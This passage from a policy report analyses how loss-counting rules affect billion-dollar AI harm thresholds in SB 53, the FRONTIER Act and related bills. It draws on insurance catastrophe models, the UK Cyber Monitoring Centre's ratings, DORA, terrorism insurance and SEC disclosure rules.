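(10% × $100 million) + (4% × $400 million) + (2% × $900 million) + (1% × $3 billion) + (0.5% × $8 billion) = $114 million

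The exceedance probability is the chance that losses in a given period exceed a given sum. Only two events cost the first victims more than $1 billion. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one of the two happens in a year is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 1.5%

Repeating this calculation for other sums produces an exceedance probability curve. When everyone's losses count, the annual chance is 7.3% for losses above $1 billion, 1.5% above $5 billion and 0.5% above $10 billion. Insurers often give the reciprocal, called the return period. A 0.5% annual chance is a return period of 200 years, although such a loss could still happen two years running.

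| | Insured loss | First victims' loss | Everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $32.5 million | $114 million | $343 million |
| Chance of an event above $1 billion in a year | 0.5% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Return period | 200 years | 67 years | 14 years |

The events and their frequencies are the same in all three columns, but the chance of passing $1 billion is almost 15 times higher in the last column than in the first.

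The average annual loss cannot replace the probability of passing the threshold. A company that loses $10 million to petty fraud every year has the same average annual loss as one with a 0.5% yearly chance of losing $2 billion, but only the second could pass a $1 billion threshold.

Insurers calculate exceedance probability in two ways. The occurrence version uses the loss from the largest single event in a year, and the aggregate version adds up the losses from all the year's events. SB 53 requires a single incident, so the occurrence version fits it better. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act did not require a single incident, so it is closer to the aggregate version, but its total did not reset each year as insurers' totals do. Under either text, the catalogue should include only events to which an AI model contributes.

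### Published scenarios

Insurers also publish detailed scenarios of a single event. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a scenario in which hackers damage 50 of the nearly 700 generators that supply the north-eastern United States. The damage causes a wider blackout that leaves 93 million people without power. Lloyd's put the cost to the American economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

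These totals include cascading losses. Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015) lists damage to assets and infrastructure, lost sales at electricity companies and other businesses, and indirect losses through value chains. Some of these are lost sales rather than lost value added, so the loss of income may be smaller than $243 billion. Insurers would pay far less than either total. Out-Law News reports insured losses of $21.4 billion in the milder version, about 9% of the total, and $71.1 billion in the more severe one.

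A later scenario from Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre involves a cyberattack on a major payment system, with a global loss of $3.5 trillion. Infosecurity Magazine gives a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years, depending on severity. The researchers measured the loss in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. A fall in GDP includes cascading losses but leaves out stolen money, most of the value of destroyed data, and sales that move to a rival in the same country. SB 53's property wording covers theft and destroyed data most clearly and lost output least clearly, so a developer could not directly compare the $3.5 trillion with the statute's $1 billion.

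The $3.5 trillion is also a conditional total, meaning what the attack would cost if it happened. According to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, the researchers gave it a chance of roughly 3.3%, or one in 30 years. Combining the two figures gives an average annual loss of:

$3.5 trillion ÷ 30 ≈ $117 billion

A developer deciding whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" needs both the $3.5 trillion loss and its 3.3% probability, because either figure alone could mislead. The 3.3% is the chance of only one route to a large loss, and other attacks could pass the same threshold. Lloyd's *Research methodology* explains that its scenarios are meant to support creative thinking about plausible futures rather than to predict accurately, so the 3.3% is better treated as a rough judgement than as a measurement.

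### How far commercial models disagree

Full catastrophe models estimate losses across a range of probabilities instead of for one scenario, but their results vary widely. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared the cyber models of three companies, CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS. Insurance Insider ILS's *Cyber models’ view of risk not necessarily converging* reports modelled losses of $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for a one-in-200-year event, and $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion for a one-in-50-year event. The highest estimate was about twice the lowest for the rarer event and more than four times the lowest for the more common one.

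Some of this disagreement is about which losses to count. ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* notes that CyberCube, whose estimates tended to be the highest, treats financial fraud as a significant cost of data theft. Its ransomware scenario also affects more insured companies. The three modellers differed on the average loss per company in a cloud outage. All three then updated their models, but Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the lens* (2024) found that differences remained.

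In all three models, the one-in-50-year loss is more than five times SB 53's $1 billion threshold, which implies that the yearly chance of a cyber event costing over $1 billion somewhere in the world is above 2%. The models do not estimate how much a particular AI model would add to that chance, which its developer has to assess.

### How a counting rule changes the probability

The effect of a counting rule on the probability has a simple formula if large losses follow a Pareto distribution, a common model for heavy-tailed losses. It is simpler than the lognormal curve and makes extreme losses more likely. The chance that a loss L exceeds x is:

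P(L > x) = (s ÷ x)^α

Here s is the smallest loss the formula describes, and the tail exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A loss above $2 billion is half as likely as one above $1 billion when α is 1, and about a third as likely when α is 1.5.

Now suppose a counting rule adds indirect losses, and these multiply every loss by m. The total exceeds a threshold T whenever the first victims' loss exceeds T ÷ m, so:

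P(mL > T) = P(L > T ÷ m) = m^α × P(L > T)

The table shows how much more likely an attack is to pass $1 billion once indirect losses count.

| Multiplier m | First victims' loss needed to pass $1 billion | Increase when α = 1 | Increase when α = 1.5 | Increase when α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 million | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 4 | $250 million | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
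| 5 | $200 million | 5 times | 11 times | 25 times |

Suppose one attack in 1,000 costs its first victims more than $1 billion. If m is 4 and α is 1.5, eight in 1,000 pass the threshold when everyone's losses count. An AI model that caused eight times as many of these attacks would make as large a change. Counting four times as much loss has the same effect as dividing the threshold by four, whatever the distribution.

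The m^α result assumes that the Pareto formula holds from T ÷ m to T, in this example from $250 million to $1 billion. With a lognormal curve that matches Cyentia Institute's median and average instead, a multiplier of 4 would make passing $1 billion about five times as likely. The value of α is also an assumption, because nobody has a reliable record of large AI-assisted attacks from which to estimate it. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite, so the average annual loss is useless, though the exceedance probability is still usable.

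The formula also assumes that m is the same for every attack. Observed ratios of total to direct loss mostly lie between about 1 and 5. If m were 1 for half of all attacks and 5 for the other half, regardless of their size, its average would be 3. With α at 1.5, the chance of passing the threshold would be multiplied by 6.1, compared with 5.2 if m were 3 for every attack. An assessor who uses an average multiplier will therefore understate the chance somewhat whenever α is above 1. The formula also assumes that m does not grow with the size of the attack, although it does in Hallegatte's disaster model.

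### Models of AI-assisted attacks

The research organisation SaferAI has produced the most detailed public attempt to estimate losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies four quantities:

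yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They begin with a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. In their worked example, ten skilled criminal groups each launch 200 ransomware attacks a year on small and medium-sized businesses. An attack has to get through nine uncertain steps, such as entering the network, gaining an administrator's privileges and copying data out. The chance of success at each step is between 50% and 90%, and multiplying all nine gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million:

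10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The damage per attack is $650,000 for recovery, including downtime and lost opportunities, plus $165,000 for ransom, because about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. This includes the victim's own indirect losses but not losses to its customers or suppliers. SaferAI's companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), recommends that cyber models account for attacks spreading to connected systems. Doing so in the ransomware example would raise the damage per attack.

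Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI using two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. For each quantity, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers. A computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried a similar procedure on a single quantity.

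The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack than about chances of success, and their disagreement grew as the tests got harder. They therefore disagreed most about very capable AI systems, the main focus of AI laws.

The human experts assessed only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities, the two groups' estimates of the increase in risk could differ more than tenfold.

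Estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI systems of October 2025 and rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve all the tests. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the October 2025 results are out of date. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest comparing scenarios instead.

These models cannot yet show whether a risk passes a dollar threshold, because they estimate average yearly loss. The $102 million in the ransomware example is the sum of about 128 successful attacks. If AI made such attacks ten times as frequent, the yearly total would pass $1 billion, but each attack would still cost less than $1 million. Under SB 53, the total would count towards the threshold only if a regulator could treat more than 1,200 attacks as a single incident.

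Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, and that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail. Readers can't take that probability directly from their results, because the spread shows how unsure the experts are about average harm, not how much damage varies between attacks. The curve for damage per attack also has a fixed maximum, unlike a Pareto curve. The researchers would need to replace the average damage with a separate estimate of how often damage reaches $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, and decide whose losses to include at each level.

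### Insurers' AI scenarios and exclusions

Insurers have begun to describe AI losses, but they have published few dollar figures. According to *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026), the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members' opinions in mid-2025 because credible underwriting and claims data did not exist. Respondents rated three of four loss scenarios "plausible", including the one for cyber insurance. They thought an AI error leading to a product recall was highly unlikely.

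A separate list from the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) includes indirect losses but divides them among types of insurance, so an assessor who looked only at cyber policies would miss some of them. For example, if an AI system fails at an airport and delays flights, travel insurance may pay for cancelled trips. If attackers use AI to disable an aircraft's entertainment system, the airline may claim for loss of use under an aviation policy.

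CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* proposes a framework for AI losses that extends well beyond cyber insurance. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, describes a grid that sets six families of AI events against eleven types of policy. CyberCube left every square blank so that each insurer could mark whether its own policies cover the loss, exclude it or leave the matter unclear. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM took a similar approach in September 2026. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports that they named four scenarios: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty AI output that costs a third party money, and an outage at a critical AI provider. They did not specify which policy would pay for each.

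Some insurers are excluding AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI with a January 2026 edition date. One of them removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from general liability policies, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In July, Insurance Journal quoted a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers file to use the exclusions. But most insurers have taken no position, which is the central finding of a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, according to Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

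These exclusions make insured loss a poor substitute for the loss that counts under SB 53. If a generative AI system damages $2 billion of property and every policy involved excludes that damage, the insured loss is zero, but the damage is twice the threshold. If more insurers adopt the exclusions, insured losses from AI could fall while the actual damage rises.

### Estimating losses that have never happened

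There is no record of billion-dollar attacks by AI systems to check these probabilities against, so critics can object that they are all guesses. Modellers reply that catastrophe models exist because such records are short. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, from a project that develops open-source catastrophe models, explains that modellers work from the bottom up, starting with scientific first principles. They can estimate the damage a particular hurricane would do to Miami without having seen it happen, if they know how strong the wind could be and how well the buildings would withstand it.

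This reply is only partly convincing for AI. Unlike hurricanes, attackers choose their targets and change their methods when defences improve, and SaferAI's models do not yet include defenders' responses in any detail. A hurricane also damages a limited area, whereas a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports the reinsurance broker's view that existing approaches have difficulty modelling this. Murray and colleagues accept that their method does not work for a completely new kind of attack. The number of past attackers would be zero, and multiplying that by any estimate of AI's effect would still give zero.

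The bottom-up method estimates the cost of an attack more reliably than its frequency. An assessor can find out how many companies use a cloud service, how much profit they make in a day and how long earlier outages lasted, even if no AI system has ever attacked that service. A developer could therefore make a reasonable case that a particular attack would cost $3 billion while having little idea whether its yearly chance is 0.1% or 2%.

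Even cost estimates can differ severalfold. Parametrix's and Cyence's did after the CrowdStrike outage, although modellers already knew the cause, the date and roughly how many computers had crashed.

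## Severity scales that already have a counting rule

Parametrix and Cyence could each decide which losses from the CrowdStrike outage to count, but an institution that classifies many incidents needs a rule it can apply every time. The closest precedent for AI is the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that has rated the severity of cyber events since February 2025. European financial regulation, American terrorism insurance and American securities law have quite different rules for which losses count.

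### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre gives each event a category from 1 to 5, modelled on the hurricane scale, based on the total financial loss and how many organisations lost money. An organisation counts as affected if the event cost its UK operations at least £1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. Category 1 starts at £100 million and Category 5 at £5 billion, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, written by a member of the Centre's leadership. The Centre considers an event only if it affects several organisations and there is enough information to assess it (SC Magazine UK, *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*).

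The scale combines financial loss with the number of organisations affected. Category 3, for example, covers losses between £1 billion and £5 billion that reach more than 2,700 organisations, or about one in a thousand of the UK's registered businesses. An attack that cost one bank £2 billion and affected nobody else would meet the loss criterion but not the second one. SB 53 doesn't consider how many organisations are affected, so $1 billion of damage counts equally whether it falls on one company or 10,000.

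The counting rule includes indirect and cascading losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists business interruption, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and supply chain interruption among six kinds of loss. The Centre measures interruption as lost profit plus the fixed costs a company still has to pay, because adding up lost sales would inflate the total. For rebuilding, it counts only the cost of returning systems to their earlier state, not the cost of upgrading them.

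The rule leaves out litigation and delayed effects, according to Computer Weekly. That probably excludes most reputational loss, because customers tend to leave over months. It also means that stolen data has little effect on an attack's rating. In a 2024 trial, the Centre found that some of the most talked-about attacks were not the most damaging to the British economy. Computer Weekly's example is the 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit, which hit over 2,000 organisations and compromised some 64 million people's data.

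Analysts employed by the Centre produce the estimate, and a technical committee decides the category. For the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), four to six people worked full time for over a month under two actuaries, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US*. JLR was unable to comment, so the team relied on public data and on conversations with companies in its supply chain. Five experts then tested the findings in a half-day workshop. The insurance industry set up the Centre and has a stake in how it rates events, although SCL describes the committee's members as experts from outside insurance.

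The Centre aims to finish an assessment within 30 days of detecting an event, but techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* warned that assessments might take longer in 2025. They did take longer, with the first published about eight weeks after the attacks it covered and the one on JLR about seven weeks after production stopped.

### The events it has assessed

The Centre's first assessment covered the April 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*, the Centre treated them as one event because the same attackers were probably responsible, the companies disclosed the attacks at nearly the same time, and the methods were similar. The same group claimed an attack on Harrods, but the Centre left it out because too little was known about its cause and effects. A regulator could use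 the same three tests to decide what counts as a "single incident" under SB 53, though a developer might object that missing information is a poor basis for deciding which attacks belong to an incident.

The Centre rated the combined event Category 2, with a total cost of £270 million to £440 million, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts*. The victims seem to have borne most of the cost. Insurance Business' *Tokio Marine HCC flags 2025's biggest cyber losses* puts the damage to Marks & Spencer's operating profit at about £300 million, more than two-thirds of the top of the Centre's range. The two figures may not cover exactly the same losses, since a year's profit also reflects the delayed effects that the Centre excludes.

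At JLR, much more of the loss fell on other companies. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) rated the attack Category 3 and estimated that it cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. The attackers entered only JLR's systems. The other organisations, including nearly a thousand direct suppliers, the thousands of smaller companies that supply them, and the dealerships, lost money because JLR stopped making cars.

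The published assumptions are detailed enough to reconstruct part of the total. Each week without production cost JLR's British factories a modelled £108 million in profit and fixed costs, and the factories stood still for about five weeks. The Centre then assumed that output would climb in a straight line from 8 October to early January, about 13 weeks, so that on average half the normal output was missing:

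5 × £108 million = £540 million

13 × £108 million × ½ ≈ £700 million

Together these come to about £1.24 billion, or 65% of the total, before adding the cost of rebuilding JLR's computers or subtracting what it earned by catching up later. That is consistent with the Centre's view, reported in The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, that JLR would bear over half the cost.

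The calculation also shows how much the range depends on the assumed recovery date. The Centre published it on 22 October, more than two months before it assumed production would return to normal. If the recovery had taken four weeks longer, JLR's loss alone would have grown by £216 million, enough to push the central estimate above the top of the range. The Centre warned that unexpected delays or damage to the systems that control factory machinery could have this effect. It also assumed that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. The range therefore describes the uncertainty within one scenario and leaves out some of the ways the scenario could be wrong.

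Suppose an AI model had carried out the same attack, and the losses were measured against SB 53's $1 billion threshold. At the exchange rate of late 2026, £1.9 billion is about $2.5 billion, and even the bottom of the range is above $2 billion. JLR's own share would exceed $1 billion without counting its suppliers' losses. But the Centre attributes the vast majority of the total to lost manufacturing output. If the statute's "damage to, or loss of, property" excludes lost income, the most economically damaging cyberattack in British history would probably fall well short of the threshold.

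*NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how a defect in old software stopped departures from British airports one day in September, after two messages collided within about a millisecond. Engineers restored the flight data system within three and a half hours, but airlines' schedules took days to recover. In November 2026 the Centre put the cost of the accident at about £33 million across 70 British organisations, which is below the start of Category 1.

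Almost none of this loss fell on NATS, the air traffic service whose software failed. A rule that counted only the losses of the organisation where the failure occurred would have put the cost near zero. Including overseas airlines as well as British organisations raised the upper estimate from £42 million to £76 million.

### The EU's rules for financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied in the European Union since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 tells them which costs to add up:

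- stolen money and assets for which the firm is liable
- replacing or moving software, hardware and infrastructure
- extra staff costs, such as overtime and recruitment
- fees for breaking contracts
- compensation to customers
- forgone revenue
- communication inside and outside the firm
- legal, forensic and other advice

The regulation excludes routine maintenance, insurance premiums and improvements made after the incident. Firms must ignore any money they recover and estimate any amounts they cannot yet calculate. An incident meets the economic test if the total exceeds, or is likely to exceed, €100,000.

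DORA includes indirect loss but excludes almost all cascading loss. Suppose an attack takes a bank's payment app offline for a day. The bank pays €60,000 in overtime and €30,000 in compensation, and loses €25,000 in fees. The total of €115,000 passes DORA's test, even if an insurer later refunds €40,000. A €200,000 security upgrade would not count towards the total. Sales that shops lost because the bank's customers couldn't pay would not count either, because the bank counts only its own losses.

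Reputation is a separate criterion with no monetary threshold. An incident meets it if the media report it, if different clients complain repeatedly, if the firm probably can't meet its regulatory obligations, or if the firm is likely to lose enough clients to matter to its business. An incident is usually major when it affects critical services and meets at least two of the six criteria, which also cover clients and transactions, duration, geographical spread and lost data. If critical services are affected, malicious access that could lead to data loss can be enough on its own.

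Under this arrangement, the firm does not have to put a monetary value on lost trust, but the same loss can still be counted twice. If clients leave the bank, their departure can meet the reputation criterion and the lost revenue can meet the economic one. Meeting both may be enough to make the incident major.

DORA also counts individually minor incidents together as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria. Frauds committed by thousands of copies of an AI model because of the same faulty update would easily pass this test. The Cyber Monitoring Centre first asks whether there was one attacker, which would hardly make sense in this case.

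The firm classifies its own incident and reports it in stages. It must send a first notice within four hours of deciding that the incident is major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. This deadline is workable because the first notice doesn't have to contain a reliable total. The firm then sends an intermediate report within 72 hours and, within a month of that report, a final report that replaces the estimates with actual figures.

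### Terrorism insurance

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares insurers' losses from attacks that the Secretary of the Treasury has certified as acts of terrorism. The Secretary cannot certify an attack unless property and casualty insurance losses exceed $5 million in total. The government pays only if insured losses from all certified attacks in a year exceed $200 million.

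Insured loss is easier to verify than economic loss because insurers check each claim, and their policies determine which losses count. A hotel's lost income counts only if its policy covers business interruption, so the same loss at an uninsured restaurant is left out. Reputational loss rarely counts, since few property and casualty policies cover it. The total therefore depends on what people insured. That suits a programme that exists to protect the insurance market, but it would work badly for an AI threshold, particularly now that some insurers exclude losses from generative AI.

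The $5 million minimum applies no matter how many people die. Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 260, and the insured property and casualty losses may never have reached $5 million. SB 53 avoids this result by letting either casualties or dollar losses meet its threshold.

Certification also requires a judgement that the attackers were trying to coerce the public or the government. In 2016 Treasury confirmed that the programme can include stand-alone cyber insurance, but an attack that disabled hospitals purely for ransom would probably not qualify. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the decision, and nobody can challenge it in court. By the end of 2025 Treasury had not certified any attacks.

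### Securities disclosure

Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident that is material, which in US securities law means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule sets no dollar threshold. When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave harm to a company's reputation, customer or supplier relationships, or competitiveness as examples of a material effect. A company may therefore have to disclose a theft of customer data before it has lost any sales.

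This standard handles reputation better than any of the others, because the company doesn't have to convert distrust into dollars. But it cannot support a fixed threshold, because a $50 million loss that is trivial to investors in a large bank might be vital to those in a small manufacturer. Losses at other organisations count only to the extent that they affect the company, for instance through lawsuits.

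The company makes the decision itself. It must do so "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, and then has four business days to file. If it doesn't yet know the effects, it says so and amends the filing later. The SEC can challenge a company's disclosures afterwards. In October 2024 it penalised four technology companies, including Unisys, for misleading investors about how attackers had affected them.

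### The four designs compared

| | Cyber Monitoring Centre | DORA | Terrorism insurance | SEC rule of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose losses | UK operations of every affected organisation | The reporting firm | Holders of property and casualty policies | The listed company and its investors |
| Indirect losses | Lost profit, including at suppliers | The firm's own forgone revenue | If a policy covers them | If important to investors |
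| Reputation | Mostly excluded as a delayed effect | Separate criterion without a sum | Rarely covered | Can be material without a sum |
| Deadline | Target of 30 days, often missed | First notice within 24 hours at most | No fixed number of days | Four business days after deciding |
| Who decides | Independent committee | The firm | Secretary of the Treasury | The company |
| Revision of the estimate | Range published with the first estimate | Actual figures in the final report | Certification decision is final | Amended filing |

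### What could carry over to AI thresholds

The Cyber Monitoring Centre's most useful feature for AI law is that it is an outside assessor. DORA and the SEC leave the decision to the organisation that would have to report, and an AI developer has a strong interest in a low total. The JLR assessment took about half a dozen people a little over a month, a trivial expense beside a $1 billion loss. The Centre had no legal right to see the victim's accounts, and an assessor with that right could do better. The Centre plans to start rating American events publicly in 2027, according to Computer Weekly. It could then produce the kind of total needed to apply SB 53, although the statute gives it no role.

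DORA's closed list could settle many of the arguments over SB 53's wording, such as whether "damage to property" includes overtime, legal advice or better security. The list would need additions, because DORA was written for firms counting their own costs. The Centre's category for supply-chain interruption could fill that gap, provided the list specified lost profit instead of lost sales.

A published range would show how certain a total is, but a legal threshold also needs a rule for which figure in the range counts. If an assessor puts the damage between $800 million and $1.3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.1 billion, the event meets a $1 billion threshold on the best estimate but not on the lowest. The Centre can usually avoid this problem because its categories are wide. For example, JLR's whole range fits inside Category 3.

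A separate criterion for reputation would let a law respond to lost trust without relying on share prices or guesses about customers who left. DORA's version would need tightening because media coverage can satisfy it, and almost any serious incident involving a well-known AI model will get coverage. DORA also tests whether the victim is likely to lose important clients, which would be harder to meet and closer to the actual harm.

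Attaching legal consequences to a rating may also make the rating harder to produce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests that insurers could exclude Category 5 events or that reinsurance contracts could use the categories as triggers. Such terms would be clearer than most policy wording, but a company with hundreds of millions of pounds at stake would have reason to contest the assumptions about recovery dates and supplier solvency. Companies might also share less information with the assessor.

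These institutions all assess events that have already happened. The Centre knew which company had closed, how many cars it normally made and when limited production had restarted. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to assume the equivalent facts. It could apply the Centre's list of losses to an imagined attack on a carmaker, but it would need another way to estimate how likely the attack is.

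Even after an attack, a rating would come too late for the first report. California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would all have passed before the Centre finished any of its published assessments. A regulator could still use the rating later to check whether an event had qualified.

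## Where to set the number and what should follow from it

Counting more kinds of loss makes a threshold easier to cross, but it makes a law stricter only if crossing the threshold is bad for the developer. The table shows how three texts would treat a hypothetical attack that causes $700 million in losses if only damaged and stolen property counts, and $1.3 billion if lost income counts too.

| What the threshold triggers | Text | At $700 million | At $1.3 billion |
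|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to report | California's SB 53 | Probably no report | Report within 15 days |
| A power to halt the model | Federal FRONTIER Act | No emergency order | Emergency order, if the danger of another such attack is imminent |
| Protection from lawsuits | Illinois SB 3444, which did not pass | Victims can sue the developer | Developer not liable, if it met the bill's conditions |

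A developer would argue for a narrow counting rule under the first two texts and a broad one under the third. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since an unnecessary report takes up some of a developer's staff time, while an unnecessary halt interrupts every business that uses the model. All three texts use $1 billion, though there is little reason to expect one number to suit all three purposes.

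### The power to halt a model

In June 2026 Anthropic said governments should have the power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for safeguards against misuse of that power but gives no dollar figure for the harm. The company's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October, included one. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and the table compares them with the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

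| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than $1 billion in property, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Cause | Help with weapons, including cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; escape from control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control |
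| Who can halt a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Not stated in press accounts |

The main difference is who counts the losses. Suppose the Commerce Department learns that a model is about to attack a hospital chain, and expects losses of $400 million for the hospitals and $1.2 billion in total. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could use the larger figure and halt the model immediately. If the developer demanded a hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. A court could set aside a final order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. Judges would still decide for themselves what "property" means, but they would probably accept a reasonable estimate of the losses.

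Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide both questions afresh. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or to the outside evaluators who assess the model. The government might therefore have to prove a $1.2 billion estimate in court before it could stop the attack.

The court would also have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Excluding lost income from the $1 billion threshold would make this imbalance worse, because the hospitals' lost income from cancelled operations would not help the government reach the threshold, while the developer's lost sales would still count against an order.

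Hashim also considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it would let evaluators certify themselves without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. An evaluator that wanted repeat business would have a reason to leave cascading losses out of its estimates.

Anthropic at first defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a later, longer reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law, did not absolve companies of liability and left the government's other tools in place, but he also thought it was "probably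 time to re-evaluate thresholds". He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard to the power to halt models because officials could abuse it, but that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody could use the power in an emergency.

Anthropic took its $1 billion figure from California's law, but that is a poor justification for using it here. Exceeding the figure leads mostly to assessments and reports in California, whereas in Anthropic's draft the figure determines whether the government can stop an attack before it happens. Halting a model by mistake does more harm than requiring an unnecessary report, which is a reason for a higher threshold, but a halt can also prevent the loss. Mowshowitz gives more weight to prevention because some AI disasters could be irreversible, and argues that the government should take a model down first and debate the decision afterwards.

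Mowshowitz describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. Mowshowitz thinks the July break-in at Hugging Face has strengthened the case for lowering them. A broader counting rule would probably not have brought the break-in up to the $1 billion threshold, because no published figure for it comes near that amount.

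An emergency order depends on what a model might do next, so even an incident that causes small losses could justify one. If a break-in costing $5 million showed that the same model could shut down a payment network, the relevant figure would be the estimated cost of a shutdown.

One provision of the FRONTIER Act could make such estimates easier to defend. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the U.S. House text requires a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary could publish a counting rule as one of these methods before any company had money at stake. A provisional order would not have to wait for the assessment.

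### When a high total protects the developer

Illinois considered protecting developers from liability when the harm was large enough. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February 2026. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms that its model caused if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

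Suppose a developer has published both documents and then carelessly releases a model that attacks thousands of businesses, including a bakery that loses $10,000. If the victims' combined losses come to $950 million, the bakery can sue. If the count also includes $100 million lost by the victims' customers, the total is $1.05 billion, the developer is not liable, and the bakery cannot recover its money even though its own loss is the same.

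The developer's lawyers would then have to argue that its model did more damage than the victims claimed. They would use economists to identify lost sales three steps down the supply chain, and the victims' lawyers would reply that only damaged property counts. If the developer had argued for a narrow count when deciding whether to report the attack, it would have to explain why it changed its position.

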